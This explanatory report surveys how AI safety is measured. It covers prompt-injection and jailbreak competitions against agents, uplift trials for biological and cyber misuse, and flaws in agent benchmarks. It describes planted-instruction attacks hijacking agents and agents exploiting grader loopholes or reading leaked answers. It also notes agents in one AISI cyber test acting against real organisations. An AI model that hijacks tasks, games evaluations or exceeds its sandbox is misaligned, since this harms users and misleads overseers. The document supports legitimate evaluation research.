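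These numbers are close to those of a real test. In the hijacking competition, attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded least often, in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts. Contestants broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios. If they spread their attempts evenly, each scenario got about 320, so the lack of a successful attack in any one of the other 24 rules out only success rates above roughly 1%, twice the model's overall rate.

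### Attackers who adapt

The formula wrongly assumes that real attempts are independent. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, contains evidence that this assumption can make the formula's estimates too high or too low.

CAISI used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated settings, such as an office workspace and a bank, where an agent encounters planted instructions while doing a legitimate task. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking. CAISI chose five malicious tasks, including running a harmful script and sending a login code to a stranger. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose only to 80%, although 25 independent attempts with a 57% chance each would almost certainly have succeeded at least once. This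 is probably because the tasks differed greatly in difficulty, and an attack that fails on a hard task tends to keep failing when repeated unchanged.

However, attackers can also devise new attacks. CAISI worked with red-teamers from UK AISI to develop some for this model using one random group of workspace tasks, then tried them on tasks it had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one, and the new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings. Testing with only the standard attacks would have understated how often a motivated team could hijack the model.

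CAISI also warns against relying on the average attack success rate across tasks. A hijacked agent that sends a harmless email does little damage, but one that runs a stranger's program can expose the whole computer to attack, so a low success rate on the second task may matter more than a high rate on the first.

### Two public competitions

Competitions bring in many attackers who adapt their methods. The security company Gray Swan ran the first large one for agents in March and April 2025, with sponsorship from UK AISI and several AI developers. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes. They attacked agents built on 22 models, whose names the organisers hid, in 44 simulated scenarios such as handling medical records. They made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model failed at least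 once on every type of forbidden behaviour. Attacks hidden in data that the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions on average, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent.

The organisers then selected 4,700 of the best attacks and ran them against 19 models. With one query, the attacks produced a violation in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. With ten queries, the rate was close to 100% for most models. These rates are for an attacker who starts with methods that have already worked against some model, so they should be higher than the rates for an attacker who starts without them.

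The second competition, analysed by Dziemian and colleagues, was smaller, with 464 participants and $40,000 in prizes. It was also harder, because the agent's reply generally had to show the user no sign of the attack. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers caution against reading these rates as measures of security in real deployments, because effort was spread unevenly. But most models faced a similar number of attackers, about 130 to 160, so the ranking is probably more reliable than the percentages.

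The retests showed that reusing old attacks can make a model look more secure than it is. The 44 selected attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against the other models. None of the attacks that had broken the much weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Opus, so a tester who had collected attacks only from Qwen would have given Opus a perfect score. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* makes a related case for competitions, arguing that they show what dedicated people can find against models that already resist the known attacks.

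General ability explains little of the difference in robustness between models. The AI Security Institute compared models' scores on hard science questions with their robustness in the first competition and found an R² of 0.097, so ability accounted for about a tenth of the variation. In the second competition, the correlation between ability and attack success was −0.31, which implies almost the same share and, with 13 models, could easily be chance. The institute attributes strong safeguards mostly to the effort and money that companies put into them.

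### How long does it take an expert?

A success rate averages over good and bad attacks. Testers who want to know how hard a system is to break can instead measure the expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak.

The AI Security Institute made this comparison for two leading systems released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. The first took 10 minutes to break because a publicly known weakness still worked. The second required a new method and took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

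This is a large change, but it comes from two systems in one of the most heavily defended fields. The institute found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on other recent systems. Protection can vary just as much within a single model. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that UK AISI needed about five hours to get past safeguards on biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Users can switch off any added filters, and the developer cannot patch downloaded copies.

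Newer results don't clearly continue the upward trend. The six hours for GPT-5.5 is close to the earlier seven, but the two figures aren't really comparable because the newer one concerns cyber misuse. Penligent, a security vendor, reports from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 that UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of pre-launch testing, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and countered the specific attacks before release, but the institute expected further work to uncover similar ones. Robustness also doesn't always improve from one version to the next. OpenAI saw jailbreak resistance fall in GPT-6.2 Astra, as Mowshowitz notes, and adjusted the model's refusals in response.

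### People or programs?

Automated attacks are cheap, can run continuously and are easy to repeat after a fix. They can also adapt to the model's answers, as did the programs OpenAI used to test GPT-6 Astra, which changed their approach over several turns. The company reports results by attacker budget, meaning the number of attempts allowed. The model passes at a given budget only if it avoids unsafe help in every attempt. This is more informative than a single rate because readers can look up the budget that matches the attacker they worry about.

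Developers also use automated attackers in training. Testing a model with the same attackers can overstate its resistance, because it may have learned to resist those programs' habits while remaining open to others. OpenAI therefore keeps some attackers out of training and uses them only for evaluation. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the company builds its fixed sets of test prompts from those that attacker programs wrote to break earlier GPT models, so the earlier models should be expected to do badly on them.

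FAR.AI's test allows a direct comparison of random search with expert guidance. It ran 1,000 random combinations of publicly documented techniques against each of four models, then 500 combinations guided by experts. Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 (about 6% of attempts) and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (about 2%). The expert-guided attacks found 385 (77%) and 231 (about 46%), respectively. Software ran the attacks in both cases, so the experts contributed knowledge of which combinations were promising.

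Testers also differ in skill. In the second Gray Swan competition, researchers found five families of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios and models. Four each came from a single contestant, and one of these worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios. If that person hadn't entered, the models might have looked noticeably safer. A small team of testers always risks missing such attacks. The best protection seems to be using people to find new weaknesses and programs to check how far each one extends and whether a fix has closed it.

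### What is a failed attack worth?

By December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, so a tester who finds nothing has probably stopped too early or tried the wrong things. FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks produced no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, although AISI had broken GPT-5.6 in every round before launch. OpenAI's fixes in between may explain some of the difference, but FAR.AI also deliberately used a basic set of public techniques. It calls its standard a floor, meaning that a model that fails can be broken by known methods but one that passes is not necessarily secure.

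A safeguard can be useful without being unbreakable. Almost anyone can spend ten minutes on a known trick, but needing seven hours of a specialist's time, with no guarantee of success, will stop many people. FAR.AI puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at about $58 for Grok 4.5, $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and more than $14,200 for the two models that withstood its attacks. Similarly, in OpenAI's tests of planted instructions, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra. If attempts were independent, that would cut an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries from 98% to 19%. The AI Security Institute argues that delay is also valuable because it gives governments and defenders time to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available.

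The reply is persuasive as long as each attacker has to do the work themselves, but often they don't. Once someone has spent seven hours finding a universal jailbreak and posted it online, others can use it in minutes until the developer notices and fixes it. How quickly the developer responds then matters as much as how long the jailbreak took to find. Expert time can also be a poor guide to how hard an attack is when software can replace the expert. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

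An attacker who wants a dangerous answer, and does not care which model provides it, can target whichever sufficiently capable model is cheapest to break. Among the four models FAR.AI tested, that could cost as little as $58, however well the other three are defended. But a company choosing an agent to read its email depends on the robustness of that one agent, so raising the cost of an attack from $58 to $14,200 would be a real improvement.

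## How do researchers measure whether AI helps people do harm?

A model's dangerous answer adds little risk if the person who asked could have found it with a search engine. Human uplift studies therefore compare people who have AI with a baseline of people who have only their usual tools. NAAIMES (2026), the Network's guidance for outside testers, calls this baseline the "status quo".

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than they would have done without it. A beginner who finishes a task with a chatbot might also have finished it without one, and researchers can't observe the same attempt both ways. Instead, they randomly assign beginners to work with or without AI. This makes the two groups, called arms, roughly similar in traits such as talent and patience, so if the gap in their results is too large to be luck, it probably comes from the AI. The gap can also be zero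 or negative.

### Compared with what?

For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), a project led from the nonprofit research institute RAND, Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running such studies. (An RCT is a randomised controlled trial.) Some studies allowed their control group only basic internet search, while others let it consult human experts or use other software.

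The right control group depends on what researchers want to learn. To find out whether AI as a whole has made an attack easier, they need a control group with no AI. A company deciding whether to release a new model may care more about how much more it helps attackers than the models people already have. But if testers compare each release only with the last one, they face what one interviewee called a "boiling frog" problem, in which many small increases can add up to a large one that no study reports.

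### One trial, step by step

In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran the largest public trial of AI help for novices in a physical biology laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial in enough detail for readers to follow each decision.

Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they need harmless tasks that require similar skills. Active Site used a harmless virus in five laboratory tasks that model the stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received an objective for each task but no instructions, and had to work out which of the available materials to use.

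The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. All took a four-hour course in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 to the AI arm and 76 to the internet arm. The course matters because people who have never used a chatbot may get little out of one, and a trial of them would understate what they could do after a few months of practice.

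Participants in the internet arm could use search engines, videos and online textbooks on laptops that blocked chatbots and AI search summaries. Those in the AI arm could use the same sources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In an exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in the internet arm admitted to occasionally using AI, and excluding them did not change any conclusion.

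The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous questions and answers. A trial without such safeguards comes closer to measuring how much a model could help someone who had got past them, while a trial that keeps them on measures the product the public uses.

Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and were not allowed to work outside them. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which arm they came from. Participants knew their own arm because there is no placebo for a chatbot, so their expectations may have affected how they worked.

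The researchers registered the trial before it began, and registered its statistical plan before the analysts could see who was in which arm. They lowered the pass mark for one task after the trial ended, but again before they could see the assignments. The main analysis counted the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as failures. People don't drop out at random, so excluding them could have unbalanced the arms.

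In the end, 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

### Difference, ratio and odds

Researchers can report uplift as a difference (the success rate with AI minus the rate without it) or as a ratio (the first rate divided by the second), and the choice can change the impression a result gives. If AI raises the success rate from 1% to 3%, the ratio is 3, but the difference is only 2 percentage points, or 20 more successes per 1,000 people who try. If AI raises it from 50% to 70%, the ratio is only 1.4, but the difference is 20 points, or 200 more successes per 1,000 people.

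For Active Site's main outcome, the ratio was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), and the difference was −1.4 points (roughly −10 to +7). The estimate of the ratio is very imprecise, but the estimate of the difference is fairly informative. The models almost certainly did not raise the success rate by 20 points, but they could have doubled it, because it was so low to begin with.

Many studies report an odds ratio instead:

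[p₁/(1 − p₁)] / [p₀/(1 − p₀)]

An odds ratio is close to the ordinary ratio of success rates only when success is rare. UK AISI's study of non-experts writing a virus-recovery protocol produced an odds ratio of 4.7. If 5% of the control group had written a feasible protocol, this would imply about 20% with AI, or four times as many. If 50% had, it would imply about 82%, or 1.6 times as many. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* made the common mistake of treating the odds ratio as a ratio of success rates, reporting the result as "almost five times more likely".

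### How many people does a trial need?

To compare two success rates, researchers need approximately this many people in each arm:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it is really there. For a rise from 5% to 10%, the formula gives

7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 430

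That is 860 people in total, a large number to supervise in a laboratory for eight weeks. About 80 people per arm are enough to detect a rise from 20% to 40%.

Active Site planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. The tasks proved much harder, and the internet arm's success rate was 6.6%. At that rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12%.

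The other measurements suggest that AI helped a little, though it may not have helped at all. In the task of growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. When the researchers split the tasks into 22 steps, the AI arm had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A statistical model that pooled all five tasks estimated the ratio of success with AI to success without it at 1.42 for a typical task, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) of 0.74 to 2.62. But the team devised the pooled analysis after completion rates proved low, so it is weaker evidence than an analysis planned in advance.

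### Larger effects on written work

The gains are much larger for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on hard biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions, alternating between AI and internet-only access so that each person's results could be compared across the two. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds typically did one programming task each, either with AI or with internet access only.

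After statistical adjustment, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The researchers describe this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The ratio of the two accuracy rates is about 3.5. On a test of practical virology knowledge, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%.

Models working alone often did better than novices who used them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% and the assisted novices 25%, so the novices must have ignored or spoiled some good answers. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Uplift could therefore grow without new models, as people learn when to trust existing ones.

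The assisted novices did beat the best model on one test, by 27.8% to 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that people and models can work well together on open-ended questions. However, a few participants found some of that test's questions online, so the result isn't strong evidence.

Developers run similar trials before releasing their models, usually with fewer people. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one by Anthropic in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, listed no such trial for the six other developers it examined. A comparison of uplift studies in *A Threshold Exceedance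 Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) gives Anthropic's results as ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

In April 2026 Anthropic reported two more biology trials, for Claude Mythos Preview. In the virology protocol trial, average scores ranged from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 with the model working as an agent, according to *Section 2*, an online summary by hugobowne. The higher score is 2.5 times the control score, but this does not mean that 2.5 times as many people could have made the virus. Participants with Mythos Preview still averaged 4.3 critical failures, and a single one could ruin the work.

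Companies combine such trials with expert red-teaming and automated tests to judge how much a model could help people do harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The company judges, with some uncertainty, that the model cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

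### Why laboratory results are weaker

Participants can complete a written task by pasting in a model's answer without understanding it, but in a laboratory they have to turn the text into skilled movements and judge by eye whether something has gone wrong. Participants in both arms of the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. The models could also accept images, but 40% of participants in the AI arm never uploaded one.

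Novices have trouble noticing a model's mistakes. In the Active Site task where participants had to select exact materials, the models often recommended the wrong ones. People with AI submitted their first requests sooner but requested the right materials no more often than the internet group.

The scoring also differs. A written test gives credit for each correct answer, whereas Active Site's main outcome required success at three tasks in a row. Someone with a 40% chance of success at each of three independent tasks has about a 6% chance of completing all three. Raising each chance to 50% would increase that to 12.5%, but a trial of 150 people would probably be too small to detect the difference.

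The internet arm also had eight weeks to find good sources and learn from failed attempts. In the one benchmark where Zhang and colleagues saw no uplift, they had given every participant the key scientific paper. People without AI scored 58% and people with it 53%. This result is less reliable because of an error in the instructions, but it fits the idea that models help novices partly by finding the right information quickly, so a person with a search engine may catch up given enough time.

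UK AISI reports more positive results from its own laboratory work, though it gives little detail. It says that novices with a language model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who interacted with the model more were more likely to succeed. Neither result measures uplift. More than half of the internet-only group in Active Site's study managed to grow cells without AI, so success with a model doesn't show that the model was necessary. Heavier use may also go with success because keen participants both ask more questions and work harder. In Active Site's cell task, heavier users of AI were not significantly more likely to succeed.

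### Cyberattacks

UK AISI commissioned RAND to run a hacking trial in which 157 people attempted three simulated attacks between September 2025 and January 2026. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) found that AI had mostly insignificant effects. Almost nobody could complete the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds.

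AI helped most in the opening stages. The researchers suggest that it gave novices some basic skills and enough encouragement to keep going. Among novices who finished a challenge, those with AI were 2.2 times as fast, although this difference was not statistically significant either. The comparison also includes only those who finished, and AI may have affected which novices did. The models' safeguards were on, and half of the AI group had requests refused. The trial therefore tested the products as sold, and may understate how much the same models could help someone who used a jailbreak.

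The finding that novices gain most is far from settled. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports the opposite pattern in a competition run by the company Hack The Box, with 120 teams using AI agents and 958 human-only teams. Experienced teams gained a lot, and less skilled ones did worse. But the teams were not randomly assigned, so those with agents may have differed in other ways. They also used agents rather than chatbots, and directing an agent may take more expertise than questioning a chatbot.

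### Feeling helped and being helped

A survey of users would be much cheaper than a trial, but people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. METR showed this in 2025 with 16 experienced software developers working on their own projects. For each of 246 tasks, it randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet the developers thought it had made them faster (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*).

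METR (2026) describes a larger study, begun that August, in which many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI, and one completed none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. The study was therefore losing the people and tasks for which AI helped most. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent ran, so their recorded times were unreliable.

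Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who returned from the first study (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 new developers (15% less to 9% more). METR thinks AI probably does speed developers up now, but considers these numbers very weak evidence of how much. Bowley objects to posts that presented the 18% as an established gain.

People's perceptions were also misleading in the biology studies. During the Active Site trial, people with AI came to think it was less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices who were completely sure of their answers scored about 45% with AI and 35% without. An attacker who similarly overestimated a chatbot could waste months on a bad plan, or attempt something they would otherwise have thought too difficult.

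### Design standards

RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) organises good practice for evaluating general-purpose AI (GPAI) into four stages: design, implementation, execution and documentation. The suggestions aim for internal validity (the AI caused the measured difference), external validity (the result holds outside the study) and reproducibility. The interviews by Paskov and colleagues show what this involves in practice.

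When designing a study, researchers should state which existing tool or way of working the AI replaces. One interviewee proposed asking experts before the study what each possible result would imply about the real world, so that nobody can reinterpret the result afterwards. When recruiting, researchers can measure participants' skill with AI and balance it between the study groups.

The model should stay the same throughout the study. Companies update their products without notice, and one interviewee saw the same model begin to refuse more requests while the team was still planning its trial. Active Site's participants gained access to ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final weeks, so the trial measured access to a changing set of models. Researchers also have to keep the control group from using AI. They can supply restricted laptops, keep the groups apart, and let participants admit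 to cheating at the end without losing their pay.

Documentation is often the weakest stage. Another interviewee complained that developers may not report whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned an operation. A company can reasonably keep dangerous details secret and still publish the number of participants, the time limit and the confidence interval.

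### Objections to uplift trials

The AI models tested in these studies are out of date before the results appear. RAND published its hacking trial in May 2026. By June, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre et al., 2026) had shown that newer AI agents could solve each of the same challenges in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with only simple prompts and a little supervision. The May report would therefore have badly misled anyone who took it as a description of current AI.

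But a trial can remain useful as a baseline after its estimate of uplift is out of date. Because people with 2025 chatbots had struggled for up to eight hours in this one, the researchers could say that attacks once out of reach for novices and fairly technical users had become easy. Such comparisons work best for digital tasks, which an agent can attempt without a human partner, while a new laboratory result still requires a new group of people. Knowledge benchmarks are a cheaper proxy, but the models in Active Site's trial were already strong on biology benchmarks and helped novices only modestly.

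Small samples are harder to defend because they can miss large effects. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants, and some had fewer than 20. With ten people per arm and a pass-or-fail outcome, AI would have to raise the success rate from 10% to about 60% for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Researchers can get more information from the same participants by scoring each step, or by having everyone work both with and without AI. Institutions can also use the same standard tasks and combine their results. Even then, researchers should not treat a statistically insignificant result from a small trial as evidence of safety.

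Volunteers also differ from real attackers. A student on an hourly wage may give up where a fanatic would persist, and a criminal group may have money and specialists. Comparing volunteers with and without AI would cancel out these differences if AI helped everyone equally, but the hacking studies suggest that the benefit depends on skill, and they disagree about who gains more. Researchers therefore need to test people at several skill levels and report each group's results separately. They can offer bonuses for success to increase motivation, but probably not to the level of someone prepared to spend years on an attack.

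Proxy tasks also leave out hard steps. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and its participants never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. These omissions make success easier, so people who fail at the proxy would probably fail at the real task too. But AI could still provide more uplift on the real task than on the proxy. If AI is especially good at a missing step, such as planning or finding suppliers, a trial could show no uplift even though AI would make a large difference to the whole project. One interviewee also pointed out that finding no uplift on one route to an attack does not rule it out on untested routes.

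## How are AI agents evaluated?

The AI agents that solved RAND's hacking challenges worked with little supervision. Such an agent chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one, and sometimes takes hundreds of steps. Testers often have to grade the changes it made to a file, database or network, because it leaves no written answer.

### One task, from prompt to grade

A harmless task in the style of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, might have software play an airline customer who wants to move a booking from Tuesday to Thursday. The testers write the request, the airline's rules and a small database of bookings.

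They also choose the agent's tools, which here let it look up a booking, search for flights, change a booking and charge a card. The task would be impossible without the flight search, and an agent with direct access to the whole database might find a shortcut.

The scaffold gives the model the request and the list of tools. It runs whichever tool the model chooses, returns the result and prompts the model for the next step. On long tasks it must also manage the model's memory. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, used a scaffold that replaced earlier steps with a summary once the text passed 130,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes).

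The sandbox contains a copy of the database, so the agent cannot charge a real card. Testers reset it before each run, because a booking left over from the last attempt could help or confuse the agent. A hacking test needs a much stronger sandbox. AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations.

Finally, testers set a budget, a limit on the tokens, steps, time or money an agent can use. Changing a flight might take a dozen steps, but McFadyen and colleagues allowed 30 million tokens per attempt for some software problems.

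Suppose the agent looks up the booking, confirms the customer's identity and reads that this fare allows changes for $50. It finds a Thursday flight, gets the customer's agreement, changes the booking and charges the card. A program then compares the database with the correct final version, which has the new flight, one $50 charge and no other changes. The two match, so the agent passes.

An agent that never checked the customer's identity would leave the same database as one that did. To catch this, testers have to use the transcript to score the agent's steps as well as the outcome. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to check τ-bench transcripts against four rules. The agent had to verify identities, charge and refund the right amounts, make no unauthorised changes and resist customers who tried to get around the airline's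 policy. Charging or refunding the wrong amount was the most common violation.

Testers can also use the path to give partial credit. This is useful on very long tasks, where a pass or fail would give the same score to an agent that stopped at the first step and one that stopped just before the last.

### When the grader is wrong

If the customer's fare doesn't allow changes, the agent should refuse and leave the database unchanged. But an agent that does nothing also leaves it unchanged, so it can pass the task. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports this flaw in τ-bench. An agent that returned only empty replies passed 38% of the airline tasks, while one built on OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 35%.

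The researchers set two conditions for a sound agent test. Task validity means that an agent can succeed if and only if it has the ability the test is supposed to measure. Outcome validity means that the grader passes an attempt if and only if the agent actually succeeded. Of ten popular benchmarks, seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results.

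Some of the errors were large. An agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a set of software jobs, without completing any of them. In KernelBench, agents write programs for graphics chips. Its checks covered too few kinds of input, which overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. KernelBench also left the right answers in the chip's memory, where an agent's program could read them. On SWE-bench Verified, incomplete tests made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong.

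Benchmark errors can also make agents look worse than they are. In WebArena, which has agents carry out tasks on simulated websites, limits on how often they could load pages made some tasks impossible.

Zhu and colleagues turned these lessons into a checklist. Testers should make sure the agent can't access the answers, clear the environment between tasks and fix the version of everything in it, including any websites. They can prove that each task has a solution by writing a program that solves it. They should also look for odd results in trial runs. If agents keep failing an easy task, it may be broken, and if they succeed only on hard tasks, they may have found a shortcut.

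The checklist also covers grading. A program that searches a reply for the expected words has to accept paraphrases, handle negation, and fail an agent that lists every possible answer. A program that checks a database should also check the parts the agent had no reason to change. For the airline task with the unchangeable fare, it would be natural to also require a correct explanation to the customer, so that an empty reply would fail.

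When the researchers applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, they reduced its overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a newer benchmark that follows the same advice. The agent under test cannot access the final test data, a second agent calculates the score, and a third inspects every transcript for attempts to game the evaluation. The benchmark does not yet compare agents with human researchers.

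### Can the agent do it again?

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time can still be unreliable when it has to succeed repeatedly. If its failures are independent, its chance of five successes in a row is about 59% (0.9⁵), and its chance of ten is about 35%.

Rabanser and colleagues measure how much an agent's results vary between runs of the same task. For a task with success rate p, they calculate

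(2p − 1)²

and average the result over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. A 90% success rate on a task gives 0.64. Since consistent failure earns as much as consistent success, the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

An extended version of the study behind Princeton University's comment to NIST tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that involve web browsing and files. The researchers repeated the tasks, reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail. Most models coped well with failed tools and new formats, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded. Across repeated runs, models tended to choose the same kinds of action but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent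 as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

Newer models are better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence is closer to how often they are right. But calibration alone doesn't help anyone decide which work to check, because a model that is right 80% of the time could be well calibrated by reporting 80% confidence for everything. On GAIA, the latest models were no better than earlier ones at distinguishing their successes from their failures, and some were worse.

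Overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. This is limited evidence about agents in general, since it comes from two benchmarks with one scaffold each. The researchers leave safety violations out of the overall score, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% could still have a high average.

### How long a task can an agent complete?

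A score of 60% on one benchmark is hard to compare with 60% on another. METR instead measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, meaning the time a human expert needs for them. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts an agent will succeed half the time.

METR first pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates. The collection contains more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR adjusts the agent's scaffold on a small development set, then runs the agent six times on each task in a separate test set. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

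p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × log₂(h/t)))

Here p is the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and s is the slope, which is the increase in the log-odds of success, log(p/(1 − p)), each time the task length halves. As *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* explains, the method comes from item response theory, which exam designers use to relate a candidate's ability to the difficulty of a question.

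An agent with a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.7 has log-odds of 0.7 on a 2-hour task, or a 67% chance of success. An 80% chance corresponds to log-odds of about 1.39, which takes about two halvings of task length (1.39/0.7), so the 80% horizon is about 1 hour. By the same formula, the 99% horizon is about two and a half minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because estimating them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

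A 4-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR compares agents with a new hire or freelancer, and someone who already knew the project would often be faster.

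METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months over six years. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a larger set of tasks and found almost the same long-run doubling time, but a doubling time of only 131 days for models released since 2023.

The method needs tasks that the agent fails, and METR is running out of them. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks used for the original measure took people 8 hours or less. Even the larger set had few tasks that the latest models failed. As a result, the estimates have become very uncertain. Understanding AI reported an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

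A few tasks could sway the estimate even when agents were weaker. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved almost 60% of the tasks that took people one to two hours, yet its 50% horizon was only 59 minutes. The model had failed every task that took people two to four hours, which lowered the whole curve.

METR argues that the trend is so steep that such errors matter little for forecasts. If horizons double every 131 days, an estimate that is half the true value puts a forecast off by only 131 days. This argument holds if the error is about the same for every model, but it is less convincing when the newest models have the least certain estimates, because the slope of the trend is then uncertain too.

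### A larger budget changes the score

An agent that hasn't solved a task after 2.5 million tokens may be unable to solve it, or may only have run out of tokens. This distinction mattered less with older models, which soon got stuck and gained little from a larger budget. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that this changed with models released from November 2025. AISI and the security company Irregular gave agents much larger budgets than usual, and AISI found that agents solved about 8% of its tasks only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

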